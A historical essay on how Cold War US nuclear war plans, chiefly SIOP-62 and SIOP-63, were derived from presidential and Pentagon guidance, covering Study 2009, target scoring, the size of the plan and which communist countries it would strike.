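# How US Nuclear War Plans Turned Political Guidance into Targets, 1960–1991

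## The chain from presidential directive to strike plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the United States' plan for strategic nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. It assigned Air Force and Navy bombers and missiles to specific targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and set when each weapon should arrive. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman) defined it for President Kennedy as the plan for using American atomic forces in the "initial attack" on strategic targets.

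The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), a military staff near Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the US nuclear war plan from 1960 to 1992. Its director was also the general in charge of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that operated the bombers and land-based missiles. Presidents and the officials below them put in writing what an attack should achieve, and the staff turned that guidance into aiming points, weapons and timetables. Throughout the plan's history, there was a recurring question of whether it served the purpose stated in the guidance.

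### From the White House to Omaha and back

The chain began with a presidential decision. In 1960 this was Eisenhower's approval of a National Security Council action that followed a briefing on Study 2009, General Hickey's study of how to mix military and other targets. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, by the president's science adviser, traces the planning staff's orders to that approval. Later presidents signed directives written to guide nuclear planning, including Nixon's National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), Carter's Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) and Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13). *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) summarises the last two, which deal with classes of target, such as nuclear forces, leadership and industry, and with the choices a president should have when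 ordering an attack.

The defense secretary's own policy became part of the chain in 1974, when James Schlesinger signed the first Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy (NUWEP). Before then, a secretary who wanted a different plan had to work through the Joint Chiefs' guidance, as Robert McNamara did for the second SIOP. The NUWEP turned Nixon's directive into instructions that planners could use in their calculations. For instance, Schlesinger called for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy. He described limited attacks, the part Nixon cared about most, only in general terms.

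The next document in the chain was the Joint Chiefs' targeting policy, the National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy (NSTAP). In *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates sent the 1960 draft to Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary. The draft took up only four of the packet's twelve pages. In them Gates stated two objectives, divided the work among the commands and set the required damage in percentages. He left Omaha to draw up the list of actual targets.

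Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, infers from the staff's histories that the resulting plan, the SIOP, was essentially a stack of "strike timing sheets", one for each bomber or missile sortie. Each sheet showed how and when the weapon would reach its target without being caught in the explosion of another American weapon. Political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Burr cites, called the plan a "sheaf of computer paper".

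Gates's draft required the director in Omaha to submit the target list and the plan to the Joint Chiefs, with a summary of expected damage in each country and a note of the disputes he had settled. The Chiefs would review and approve both and set the date the plan took effect. After that, no commander could attack a listed target except as the SIOP provided.

The plan was formally supposed to return to the people who had issued the guidance, but civilian review was weak in practice. The staff assigned a task to every weapon the services made available, and Burr writes that nobody, military or civilian, was responsible for deciding how many weapons the plan should contain. Pentagon civilians gained some control of the process only in the mid-1980s.

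### Several commanders, the same targets

Until 1960 there was no single nuclear war plan to review. SAC was the only atomic force until 1951, when smaller weapons began to give aircraft carriers and the overseas commands an atomic role, and each commander planned his own strikes. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history commissioned by the Pentagon, traces the attempts to coordinate these plans.

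The military set up Joint Coordination Centers in late 1952. Exercises soon showed that strikes had to be coordinated before a war started, and in 1954 the Joint Chiefs asked each commander for a target list in advance. The following year SAC hosted a conference to find a way to coordinate the strikes. The delegates agreed only to keep meeting, and they met every year through 1958.

The conferences' basic defect was that commanders exchanged lists of targets that interested them without establishing whether they meant to attack those targets or could do so in time. They also could not be sure how many weapons they would have, because the Joint Chiefs "allocated" part of the stockpile to them for planning without handing it over. In 1957 and 1958 the conferences did not significantly reduce the number of targets that two or three commands each intended to hit. Every exercise from 1958 to 1960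 revealed more than 200 conflicts in the timing of aircraft over their targets. In a war, with communications failing, such conflicts could have caused needless losses of aircraft and crews.

The Navy disliked the system as much as SAC did, but for a different reason. Ships gave away their position when they had to report by radio. The Air Force proposed putting all long-range nuclear weapons under one strategic command, while the Navy wanted the services to keep cooperating under the Joint Chiefs. The dispute became urgent because the Navy's new submarine-launched missile, Polaris, was due in 1960, and a single command would have taken control of it from the Navy.

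### Gates, Burke and the decision of August 1960

Gates inherited the quarrel in December 1959. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, a record of a talk before the August decision, he reported holding fifteen meetings with the Joint Chiefs about it. He complained that coordination at the annual conferences happened "without benefit of referee". He also told Eisenhower that the Navy did not plan to deliver some of its warheads until about fifteen days into a war. Gates wanted a single plan but not a single strategic command, and he believed that only SAC, with its experienced targeting staff and computers, could produce the plan. Eisenhower had toyed with ordering the Joint Chiefs to write an integrated plan within six months or lose their jobs.

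On 10 August 1960 Gates put his proposal to the Joint Chiefs. The commander of SAC, General Thomas Power, would also hold the separate post of Director of Strategic Target Planning, acting as the Chiefs' agent. His deputy would come from another service, and officers from all the services would join the staff. Power would settle disagreements himself so that the staff could finish its work, and report them to the Chiefs afterwards.

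Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, asked to see the president. They met the next day for two hours with Gates, his deputy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Nathan Twining, all of whom opposed Burke. Our account of the argument comes largely from Burke's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, published by the Office of the Historian, in which he admitted that he had probably forgotten many of the comments. Burke accepted that there should be one plan, but he objected to SAC writing it and to fixing every route and timing for other commanders' forces. He thought Gates expected a short target list and would get a long one.

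Burke argued that if the Joint Chiefs' organisation could not make the plan, it would have great trouble checking it, especially in a hurry. He was blunter the day after the meeting, when he spoke to the civilian head of the Navy. In the National Security Archive's transcript, *Admiral Burke's Conversation with Secretary Franke* (1960), he estimated that 600 people would need three months to work out the plan, while Gates proposed to bring the Chiefs to Omaha for three days to look it over. "It is a snow job," he said. He compared the officers whom the other services would send to Omaha to a bug in a piece of plastic, which does not control the plastic. He also feared that whoever held the figures would end up setting the number of weapons the country bought.

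Burke was hardly neutral. Gates thought the Navy had the most to lose, and in private Burke's language about SAC was close to paranoid; he likened its methods to those of the Communists. But his case for checking the plan holds whatever his motives, because a reviewer who sees only a finished plan and a damage summary has to take the assumptions behind them on trust. Burke therefore asked for the raw data, the working data and the machine cards. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1960), Gates agreed when they met again on 15 August that the Chiefs should have all of it. Gates also argued for acting at once, because he expected the next administration, whoever won the election, to reorganise more radically. He thought his scheme would save the Navy from losing its nuclear forces to a single command.

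Eisenhower regarded the matter as mostly procedural. According to Burke, he generally agreed with Gates but declined to make a final decision that he might have to revise before leaving office. SAC, with a joint staff, would draw up a target list and a plan by November or early December. The Joint Chiefs and the services could then analyse and correct them and bring any remaining dispute back to him. He added that the plan covered only the first strike, meaning the first 24 hours, after which the regional commanders would use their forces as they saw fit under the Joint Chiefs.

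Gates issued his decision on 16 August. The trial arrangement became permanent, much as Burke had feared. The staff was nominally joint, but SAC supplied about four-fifths of it. According to Wainstein and colleagues, 219 of the 269 posts in its first staffing table came from SAC's own resources, 29 from the Navy, 10 from the Army, 8 from the rest of the Air Force and 3 from the Marines. Burr writes that Eisenhower was dismayed by the destructiveness of the first plan but approved it.

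### The planners' vocabulary

A *desired ground zero* is the point at which a planner aims a weapon. Where a steel works, a munitions factory and a railway yard lay close together, the staff could treat them as a "target island" and choose one aiming point to destroy them all. There were therefore fewer ground zeros than installations under attack.

*Counterforce* means attacking the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities and industry. Twining, then head of the Air Force, endorsed the idea in 1954, saying the United States could now aim "to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him". The distinction was less clear in practice, since some military targets stood in or near cities.

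Several other terms depend on how much notice the United States would have. The planners defined them in September 1960, in minutes that Blouin and Ingelido circulated in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. *Strategic warning* is enough notice for a commander to prepare and position his whole force. *Tactical warning* ordinarily means detecting that an attack has begun, but the planners defined it as the time a weapon could be expected to survive enemy action. The *alert force* is the part of the force always ready to launch within that time. The *follow-on force* needs hours or days of preparation, and the planners did not count on using it effectively without some strategic warning.

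*Retaliation* is a strike made after the enemy has attacked, and it might have to rely on the alert force alone. *Preemption* is a strike made first, in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. To the country being struck, it would have looked the same as an unprovoked first strike. According to the official history of the second SIOP, preemption required "unequivocal strategic warning" of an impending attack on the United States or its allies. Burr notes that the SIOP consistently included a preemptive option, and that a false warning could have started an accidental war.

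### Plans and directives, 1960–1992

The first plans were numbered by fiscal year, so SIOP-62 was the plan for fiscal 1962. Later plans had serial numbers, with letters for revisions. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff dated the versions of the 1970s in its own histories. One volume covers revisions L and M of SIOP-4, another (1977) covers the next three revisions, and a further volume covers the period from revision P to September 1978.

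| Date | Guidance or plan | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Draft targeting policy (NSTAP); order to write the SIOP | Gates |
| April 1961 | SIOP-62 in effect | JSTPS, with the Joint Chiefs' approval |
| August 1962 | SIOP-63 in effect; its structure lasts into the mid-1970s | JSTPS, with the Joint Chiefs' approval |
| 1972 – December 1974 | SIOP-4, revisions L to OX | JSTPS |
| January 1974 | NSDM-242 | Nixon |
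| 1974 | First NUWEP | Schlesinger |
| From January 1975 | SIOP-4, revision P | JSTPS |
| Early 1976 | SIOP-5 in effect; revisions A and B follow by September 1978 | JSTPS |
| July 1980 | PD-59 | Carter |
| Late 1980 | New NUWEP | Defense Secretary Harold Brown |
| 1981 | NSDD-13 | Reagan |
| 1992 | US Strategic Command takes over the JSTPS's work | – |

### What the evidence consists of

The US government has never declassified a SIOP, so historians work from related documents. They were still doing so in 2018, when the National Security Archive published *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies*. The Archive is a private research group in Washington that presses for the release of such records.

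The staff histories are the richest of these papers. Historians at Strategic Air Command (SAC) wrote one almost every year, including *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), which covers the making of SIOP-63. In the 1990s the Pentagon released the histories of the first two plans with the important passages removed. Further requests and appeals restored much of the text in 2007 and 2009, but some details were still withheld, for example the separate numbers of aiming points in China and Eastern Europe. The histories are good sources on procedure, but the historians worked for the command whose chief directed the planning and were unlikely to look for his mistakes.

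Briefing records show what presidents were told. The text of Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-62 survives, but a memorandum from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs may be the only record of his September 1962 briefing on SIOP-63. Memoranda like Burke's were written close to the events but are partisan, while interviews rely on older memories. George Rathjens, who inspected the planning with Kistiakowsky in 1960, described the visit in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986).

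The public record is also more detailed for the first two plans than for those of the 1980s. For the first two, it includes percentages, target counts and the objections of named commanders. The presidential directives of the 1980s are largely public, but the records showing how far the planners departed from them remain classified, according to Burr. Even released records can be withdrawn. A Joint Chiefs report of June 1961 with casualty estimates for SIOP-62 went online for the fiftieth anniversary of the Berlin crisis, then disappeared from the website, probably at the Defense Department's request.

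## Turning the objectives of 1960 into a target list

Enough documents are public to trace the first plan, SIOP-62, from Eisenhower's request to the finished target list. A briefing he heard in November 1958 prompted the request.

### Study 2009 and the test of "prevailing"

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body under the National Security Council, estimated every year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarises its reports. In the 1958 scenario, a Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons killed 50 million Americans. The American reply, which Eisenhower had told the staff to aim at both military targets and cities, killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within thirty days, about a fifth of the population of the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

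Eisenhower thought this was about the right amount of destruction. He said the attack would already paralyse the Soviet Union and that it would be wrong to "require a 100 per cent pulverization". He asked for a study of which kind of retaliation would best deter a Soviet attack. The study was called Study 2009, after the number of the council action that recorded his request.

Army Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, who ran the subcommittee's staff, finished the study on 30 October 1959. The subcommittee's regular members, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took no part in it. Looking ahead to 1963, Hickey compared an attack on mainly military targets, an attack on mainly urban and industrial targets, and an "optimum mix" of the two. For each, he asked whether the ability to carry it out would deter the Soviet Union, and whether it would let the United States "prevail"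 if war came anyway. Official policy defined prevailing to mean that the United States would "survive as a nation" and its enemies would have "lost their will and ability to wage war".

Hickey found shortcomings in attacking only military targets and in attacking only cities. Attacking military targets alone could leave the Soviet and Chinese economies able to support the war, a shortcoming the Joint Chiefs cited in 1961. He found no major drawback in attacking a mix of military targets and cities. A successful attack on this mix would destroy most of the enemy's means of delivering nuclear weapons and most of his control centers, slow the movement of his forces and paralyze his war industries indefinitely. Casualties would exceed 35 percent of the population in the Soviet Union and 15 percent in China. The United States would then hold "a position of relative advantage from which to ultimately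 prevail".

A relative advantage is much less than the official definition required, since a country can be in better shape than its enemy and still be ruined. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in Kennedy's White House, found that the military planners also thought in relative terms. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), which includes a summary of SIOP-62, he wrote that if the United States lost 30 percent of its people and the Soviet bloc lost 60 percent, the planners would say the United States had "somehow or other" won the war. Hickey did not expect his conclusion to last. He thought that once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles as well as bombers, prevailing would become "questionable" and American survival might be doubtful.

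The study also supplied the percentages that planners later used. Certain destruction was impractical and too expensive, so Hickey proposed a 90 percent probability of achieving a stated degree of damage. He questioned whether a target that did not merit 90 percent was worth attacking at all. For the chance of getting weapons to their targets, he used a range of 75 to 90 percent. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that on 12 February 1960 Eisenhower had approved the concept of the optimum mix, set the bottom of Hickey's range, 75 percent, as the minimum, and sent them the study as a basis for planning.

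### The two objectives and how their wording changed

In his draft targeting policy of August 1960, Gates turned the optimum mix into two objectives. The military objective was to "destroy or neutralize" the bloc's strategic nuclear delivery capability and its most important military and government control centers. The urban objective was to destroy the bloc's major urban-industrial centers "to the extent necessary to paralyze its economy".

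Gates then required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to military targets directly connected with delivering atomic weapons, to the major control centers, and to half the industrial floor space in the major urban areas. These figures assumed that the weapons arrived. He separately required at least a 75 percent chance that the necessary weapons would reach each bomb release line, the point where an aircraft releases its weapon. Planners could vary the damage figures to suit the weapons and the shape of the target, and they had to count the damage from neighbouring explosions.

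The Joint Chiefs issued the final policy on 19 August, by Kaysen's account. They kept the military objective but reworded the urban one, which was now to attack the urban-industrial centers to achieve "the general level of destruction as indicated in Study No. 2009". Burr (2018), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, quotes almost the same words from the planning staff's history, so the planners in Omaha probably worked from this version. But the general war plan of the Pacific commander, CINCPAC (1961), has a different version, in which the aim is to paralyse the bloc's economy and make it "incapable of continuing war". Admiral Harry Felt signed that plan five months after the Chiefs issued the final policy. He may have copied the phrase from an intermediate draft.

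Under Gates's draft, a planner could ask whether a smaller attack would be enough to paralyse the economy, but the final text required him to match the level of destruction in Hickey's study, which few people could read. Even General Power, who directed the planning, was to receive only "selected portions" of it under Gates's draft orders. Hickey had described his level of destruction as paralysing, so the two versions may have called for similar attacks in practice. But anyone who doubted that paralysis required so much destruction would now have had to challenge Hickey's study.

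The Chiefs also narrowed the policy from the "strategic attack" on the bloc, as Gates had written, to the "initial attack", which was all that Hickey had studied. They added limits meant to protect friendly forces and allies, and to avoid alienating people in the satellite countries, whom they did not hold responsible for their governments. It is unclear whether they altered the damage percentages. Burr reports that the Pentagon confirmed the 75 percent figure for delivery but released too little about the damage figures to make sense of them, so the draft is the source for the 90 percent criteria.

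### From 80,000 entries to about 1,060 aiming points

The staff in Omaha started from the Bombing Encyclopedia, the Air Force's catalogue of more than 80,000 possible targets. The staff chose 3,729 installations from it as essential to attack and covered them with about 1,060 desired ground zeros. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the staff had analysed and screened the catalogue, but the released text of their briefing contains no rule for deciding what was essential.

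The choice of targets depended partly on whose intelligence the staff used. While the work was still going on, Paul Blackburn, a Navy staff officer, wrote in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (1960) that he and his colleagues suspected SAC of manipulating intelligence to serve its own policy and were trying to document it. He was writing to draw the Army into the Navy's quarrel with SAC, and he admitted that his information was incomplete. A month later, Burke made a milder complaint in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*. He wrote that the services had agreed on most of the intelligence, but that SAC had produced the operational part alone because time was short. In the little time they had, his officers found no significant errors.

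The step from 3,729 installations to 1,060 aiming points, each covering three or four installations on average, was less contentious. The analysts adjusted the aiming point within each target island to destroy as much of it as possible. The Chiefs told Kennedy that some 800 of about 1,000 aiming points were military. This figure describes only what the planners were aiming at. On an island with both an air base and a factory, the explosion would also have destroyed the factory and the houses around it.

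Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, breaks down the target list from a Joint Chiefs report of June 1961. The Chiefs counted 983 installations as nuclear threats, a broad category that included reserve airfields and air depots as well as bomber bases, missiles and nuclear stores. The list also had 126 government control centers in the Soviet Union and China, 23 of which shared a site with another target. In the Soviet Union it included 295 cities, nearly every one with 50,000 people or more. Kaysen gives the same number of Soviet cities and adds 78 urban-industrial complexes in China. His table lists only four targets under intercontinental missile sites and storage.

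### The "minimum" list and what the staff added to it

Gates had asked for a minimum list, and the primary targets were, in one sense, that list. According to Kaysen, they made up 2,220 of the 3,729 installations, and the staff considered them necessary to meet the two objectives. The staff then added 835 air defense installations that bombers would have to destroy on their way to the primary targets. These were added because bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, needed a path through the fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and not because the political aim required their destruction.

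The remaining 674 installations were, in Burr's summary of the staff history, "other targets" of value and opportunity. Burke said that some were additional targets the staff considered important, and others were targets the overseas commanders needed to destroy to protect their own forces. He thought the whole list was "probably bigger than necessary", and some members of the planning staff agreed.

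The trouble went back to Gates's instructions, which defined the target list in two ways. One paragraph defined it as a minimum number of targets whose destruction would achieve the objectives, and a later passage defined it as all the installations under attack in the SIOP. The two definitions agree only if the SIOP attacks nothing beyond the minimum, and Gates did not order that. He told the staff to choose targets according to the capabilities and limitations of the forces that the commanders committed. By January 1961 the Pacific commander's plan had settled the matter by giving the two lists different names. The target list included everything under attack, and the "minimum" list within it included only the installations whose destruction would achieve the objectives.

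Blackburn had foreseen this on 1 November, when he wrote that nobody had drawn up a list based on objectives and that "an open ended capabilities plan" had emerged instead. A capabilities plan starts from the available forces and finds the best use for them, whereas an objectives plan starts from the aim and works out what it requires. For the Army, which Blackburn was trying to persuade, an open-ended capabilities plan meant that the SIOP would tie up aircraft the overseas commanders needed for their own battles.

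The staff's ground rules bear him out. In the September minutes that Blouin and Ingelido circulated, the planners promised to assign only as many weapons to a target as the desired destruction required. This limited the weapons assigned to each target, but no similar rule limited the list as a whole. According to the same minutes, they were to use the follow-on force both to make the alert force's strikes more certain and to extend the attack to "lesser priority targets". So the more weapons were ready, the more targets they would attack. Similarly, the 75 percent for delivery was a minimum with no maximum. Blackburn reported that the staff was planning for as much as 97 percent at about 200 aiming points.

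### ALFA, BRAVO and OMEGA points

To build an optimum mix, the staff had to compare an airfield with a steel works. It did so by giving every target a score. Burke, who attended the presentation of the plan in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960, described the system to his fellow admirals. SAC already had two scales. ALFA points measured the importance of military installations and control centers, and BRAVO points measured the importance of urban and industrial targets. (In its account of a Navy message of April 1961, Unredacted takes Bravo to mean non-nuclear military targets. For the points, Burke's description fits better with the mix that Hickey had recommended.)

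The planners found that they could not combine the two scales mathematically, so they invented a third, OMEGA. Burke, who did not give the formula, called OMEGA points an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity". According to Kaysen, the targets on the finished list totaled about 5,000,000 points. The staff assigned the most important aiming points to the forces most likely to survive and reach them.

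In an invented example with only three targets, OMEGA is the ALFA score plus *k* times the BRAVO score, where *k* is an exchange rate.

| Target | ALFA | BRAVO | OMEGA if *k* = 0.5 | OMEGA if *k* = 1 | OMEGA if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber airfield | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port with a naval headquarters | 50 | 60 | 80 | 110 | 170 |
| Steel town | 0 | 90 | 45 | 90 | 180 |

The airfield ranks first when *k* is 0.5, the port when it is 1, and the steel town when it is 2. The port overtakes the airfield when *k* passes 0.83, and the steel town overtakes the airfield at 1.11 and the port at 1.67. With only two weapons to assign, a planner who sets *k* at 0.5 or 1 attacks the airfield and the port. If he sets it at 2, he attacks the steel town and the port, and the bombers at the airfield survive. Only the choice of *k* accounts for the difference. The port is in the top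 two at every value of *k* because it scores on both scales. This kind of scoring favours places where military and civilian targets lie close together.

The value of *k* sets how much Soviet industry counts the same as one bomber base. It cannot be calculated, because it depends on how much weight the attack on cities should have relative to the attack on bombers and missiles. Gates's draft included both objectives and a damage level for each, but no relative weights, so the staff in Omaha had to make up a value. An arbitrary value is not necessarily a bad one, but a reader of the finished list would see a single ranking and could not tell that it depended on a judgment about the purpose of the war.

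The ranking mattered most when few weapons were available. With the whole force ready, the plan covered everything on the list, and a target's position mainly affected when it would be attacked and with how many weapons. After a surprise attack, only the alert force would fly, covering only part of the list. Burke wrote that SAC was already working on a new points system, and that the Navy was trying to devise its own at the David Taylor Model Basin, its ship research laboratory near Washington.

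Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved the SIOP on 2 December, at the end of the Omaha meeting. Burke recorded that they based their approval on General Power's presentation, without studying the plan itself, and that the target list would not be available for several more days. He did not object, because Navy officers had worked on the plan, every commander thought it better than earlier plans, and he expected new instructions for the next version.

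### How large SIOP-62 was

The sources agree roughly on the size of the full attack and disagree more about the alert force.

| Source | Aiming points, alert / full force | Aircraft and missiles, alert / full force | Weapons, alert / full force | Launch options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff history, in Burr | – / 1,043 | – | – | 16 |
| Navy message of April 1961, in Unredacted | 725 / – | – | 1,706 / – | – |
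| Kaysen, 5 September 1961 | 480 / 1,077 | 874 / 2,258 | 1,447 / 3,423 | 16 |
| Joint Chiefs, 13 September 1961 | – / 1,060 | 1,004 / 2,244 | 1,685 / 3,267 | 14 |

By the Chiefs' figures, the full force had about three weapons for every aiming point. The historians Fred Kaplan and David Rosenberg saw estimates of the explosive yield in Burke's papers before the Navy closed them again. Burr reports that they put the alert force at 2,100 to 2,164 megatons, and that Kaplan put the full force at 7,847 megatons. That is an average of about 2.4 megatons per weapon in the full force.

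The three totals for aiming points differ by about 3 percent at most and probably come from successive editions of the staff's list. The edition with 1,043 aiming points had 706 in the Soviet Union. Burr gave a higher figure of around 1,700 in 2007, before the government released more of the staff history. That figure is so close to the number of weapons in the alert force that the two may have been confused.

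Each option in SIOP-62 was a launch schedule, not a choice of targets. The longer the force had to prepare, the more aircraft and missiles it could launch, and each size of force needed its own timetable. The plan of the Pacific commander (CINCPAC) suggests how sixteen options became fourteen. Its table lists separate options for 20 and 28 hours of preparation, and numbers the last entry, for full strategic warning, both 16 and 14. In the plan's text, Option 14 already covers all preparation times beyond fourteen hours. (The text counts fifteen options because it includes an Option 1A.) The planners seem to have dropped the 20-hour and 28-hour schedules and renumbered the last one. If so, Kaysen was using an older edition when he wrote of sixteen options, which might also explain why his figure for the alert force is so much smaller.

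Whatever the exact count, the expected results can be compared with the levels that Hickey and Gates had set, because Kaysen's paper includes the official estimates of what each force would do.

| Measure | Level in the guidance | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet casualties | over 35% (Study 2009) | 37% | 54% |
| Chinese casualties | over 15% (Study 2009) | 10% | 16% |
| Soviet industrial floor space destroyed | 50% (Gates's draft) | 65% | 74% |
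| Chinese industrial floor space destroyed | 50% (Gates's draft) | 53% | 59% |

The comparison is rough. Gates's 50 percent applied only to major urban areas, while the estimates cover whole countries. The estimates also assume that at least one weapon reaches every aiming point, and they exclude fallout deaths after the first 72 hours. Even so, the alert force alone would have exceeded every goal except the one for Chinese casualties. The full force would have far exceeded the goals for the Soviet Union.

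The surplus weapons made more sense as insurance against Soviet air defenses than against an attack on American bases. Kaysen pointed out that the calculations made no allowance for the destruction of bases in the United States, and that without enough warning few American bombers or missiles might get off at all. But most of the follow-on force needed hours of preparation before takeoff, and with that much warning the alert force was also most likely to survive.

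## Deciding which countries the plan attacks

Hickey's study included a casualty level for China, and the full force in SIOP-62 reached it. Nobody in 1960 could know whether China would join a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. But both objectives in the Joint Chiefs' targeting policy named the enemy as the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", so the staff in Omaha drew up one target list for the whole bloc.

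### Who belonged to the bloc

Of the 1,043 aiming points that Burr reports, 337 lay outside the Soviet Union, in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries.

A country belonged to the bloc because of its alignment, regardless of what it did in the war. The Pacific commander's plan of January 1961 named North Korea and North Vietnam as satellites. In March 1964 Goodpaster, who by then directed the Joint Chiefs' staff, explained that "bloc" covered all the Sino-Soviet nations and satellites except Yugoslavia, a communist state estranged from Moscow. The National Security Archive published his explanation.

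The alliance between the Soviet Union and China was already breaking down when Gates ordered the SIOP in August 1960. The month before, the Soviet Union had announced that it was withdrawing its technical advisers from China.

Some of the guidance distinguished the satellites from their patrons. CINCPAC told subordinate commanders to limit their attacks further in satellites where the government, the armed forces or the population opposed Moscow or Beijing. This reduced how hard the United States would hit such a country but didn't remove it from the list of countries to attack.

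### Shoup's objection and the expected deaths

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to the "attack of a single list of Sino-Soviet countries". According to the National Security Archive's summary of the planning documents, he was concerned that the plan treated every communist country alike, whether or not it was fighting the United States.

Shoup also asked General Power whether there was an option to leave out Chinese targets if China was not fighting, according to History News Network's *The Crazy Scheme Hatched by the Pentagon that Frightened Ike*. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan and was not the American way.

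These words are second-hand. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon in 1961, told The Real News Network much the same story, but with 100 million Chinese dead. He dated it to late 1959 or perhaps 1960. Late 1959 is unlikely, since Power's planning staff did not exist until August 1960. Power did not argue in either version that China would be in the war.

The Joint Chiefs estimated the deaths in June 1961, as the Berlin crisis was growing. Their report was meant to help McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, answer questions from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Unredacted gives these figures from it:

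| Country | Attacking force | Share of population | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Full force | 54% of 217 million | 108 million |
| Soviet Union | Alert force | 37% of 217 million | about 80 million |
| China | Full force | 16% of 650 million | 104 million |
| Poland | Full force | – | 2.6 million |

The first row has an error, because 54 percent of 217 million is about 117 million, not 108 million. A population of 200 million would give 108 million, so someone may have used an older or rounded population figure.

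The full-force rows apply if the United States had at least fourteen hours to prepare its bombers and missiles, and the alert-force row applies if it had almost no time. The percentages for the Soviet Union and China match Kaysen's, which left out fallout deaths after the first three days.

The death totals therefore depend on how long deaths are counted. A few weeks before the June report, the White House had asked the Joint Chiefs how many people their plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg (2023), who drafted the question, recalls that the answer was a graph of deaths, in millions, over time. A 1960 estimate for the same two countries was 285 million deaths.

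Ellsberg's question did not cover Eastern Europe, but Kennedy himself asked about Poland at a meeting with the Chiefs in January 1962. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, sent him an answer, which was still secret in 2011.

### The military case for a single list

SIOP-62 targeted Poland partly because the Soviet Union had air defenses there. Bombers were to fly in along corridors, and the first weapons would hit the defenses at the edge of the bloc. Later aircraft would fly through the gap and bomb deeper defenses and their main targets along the way, a method the Joint Chiefs of Staff called "bomb as you go". If the president spared the outer defenses, later aircraft would have to fly past working radars, fighters and missiles.

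Bases in the satellites were also a threat. A Soviet commander could have used an airfield in Poland against NATO even if the Polish government did not want to fight. The target list had one category for the "satellite air threat", which covered airfields and missile stores, and another for forces that threatened American bases and allies in Western Europe and East Asia.

The Chiefs also cited timing in defending the list. Follow-on forces depended on the results of earlier strikes, and the staff had no quick way to rework the plan after the order went out. Most weapons held back from their scheduled attack might not survive for later use. The Chiefs wanted a response simple enough to carry out after a surprise attack, with communications failing.

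These are good arguments for attacking radar sites and airfields in Eastern Europe, but they do much less to justify attacking factories there and hardly apply to Chinese cities. China did not test a nuclear weapon until October 1964. The closest thing to a reason for such attacks in the released guidance is in the objectives for SIOP-63, which called for the United States to remain militarily superior to "any potential enemies" during and after the war. By that reasoning, a country could become a target for being strong and unfriendly, even if it stayed out of the fighting.

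### What a withhold could spare

A withhold was an instruction to leave a country or a class of targets out of an attack. The guidance for SIOP-62 did not call for any, according to the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, though the finished plan provided for them to a degree. In May 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, sent the commanders a memorandum, drafted by Ellsberg, asking for more choices, including the choice to avoid attacking one or more nations of the bloc. The Chiefs and Power both replied with a list of the flexibility they already had, beginning with the "exemption of one or more specific countries or areas from initial attack".

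In September, Lemnitzer told Kennedy that he could withhold strikes on any or all of the satellite countries, except strikes on defensive targets. He could withhold those strikes too if the commanders knew early enough to change their plans before the hour of execution, but the briefing gave no deadline. This provision did not cover China. To spare China, a president would have had to rely on his general power to hold back any category of target in any area, which the Chiefs said carried "certain grave risks".

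If the Soviet Union had attacked with fifteen minutes' warning and the president had wanted to spare Poland, his order would have stopped only the strikes on Polish targets unrelated to air defense. Bombs would still have fallen on fighter bases and anti-aircraft missiles, because there would have been no time to reroute the bombers. It is unclear how many of the 2.6 million Poles the order would have saved, but it may have been few if most of them lived near air defenses.

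McNamara's Pentagon got a firmer rule in the next plan. The guidance of 30 October 1961 required the ability to withhold attacks on China and on any or all of the satellites, whichever of the new attack options the president chose. SIOP-63 took effect with these withholds on 1 August 1962. However, if the requirements conflicted when planners assigned the forces, they were to favor Option V, the largest retaliatory attack, over the ability to spare a country.

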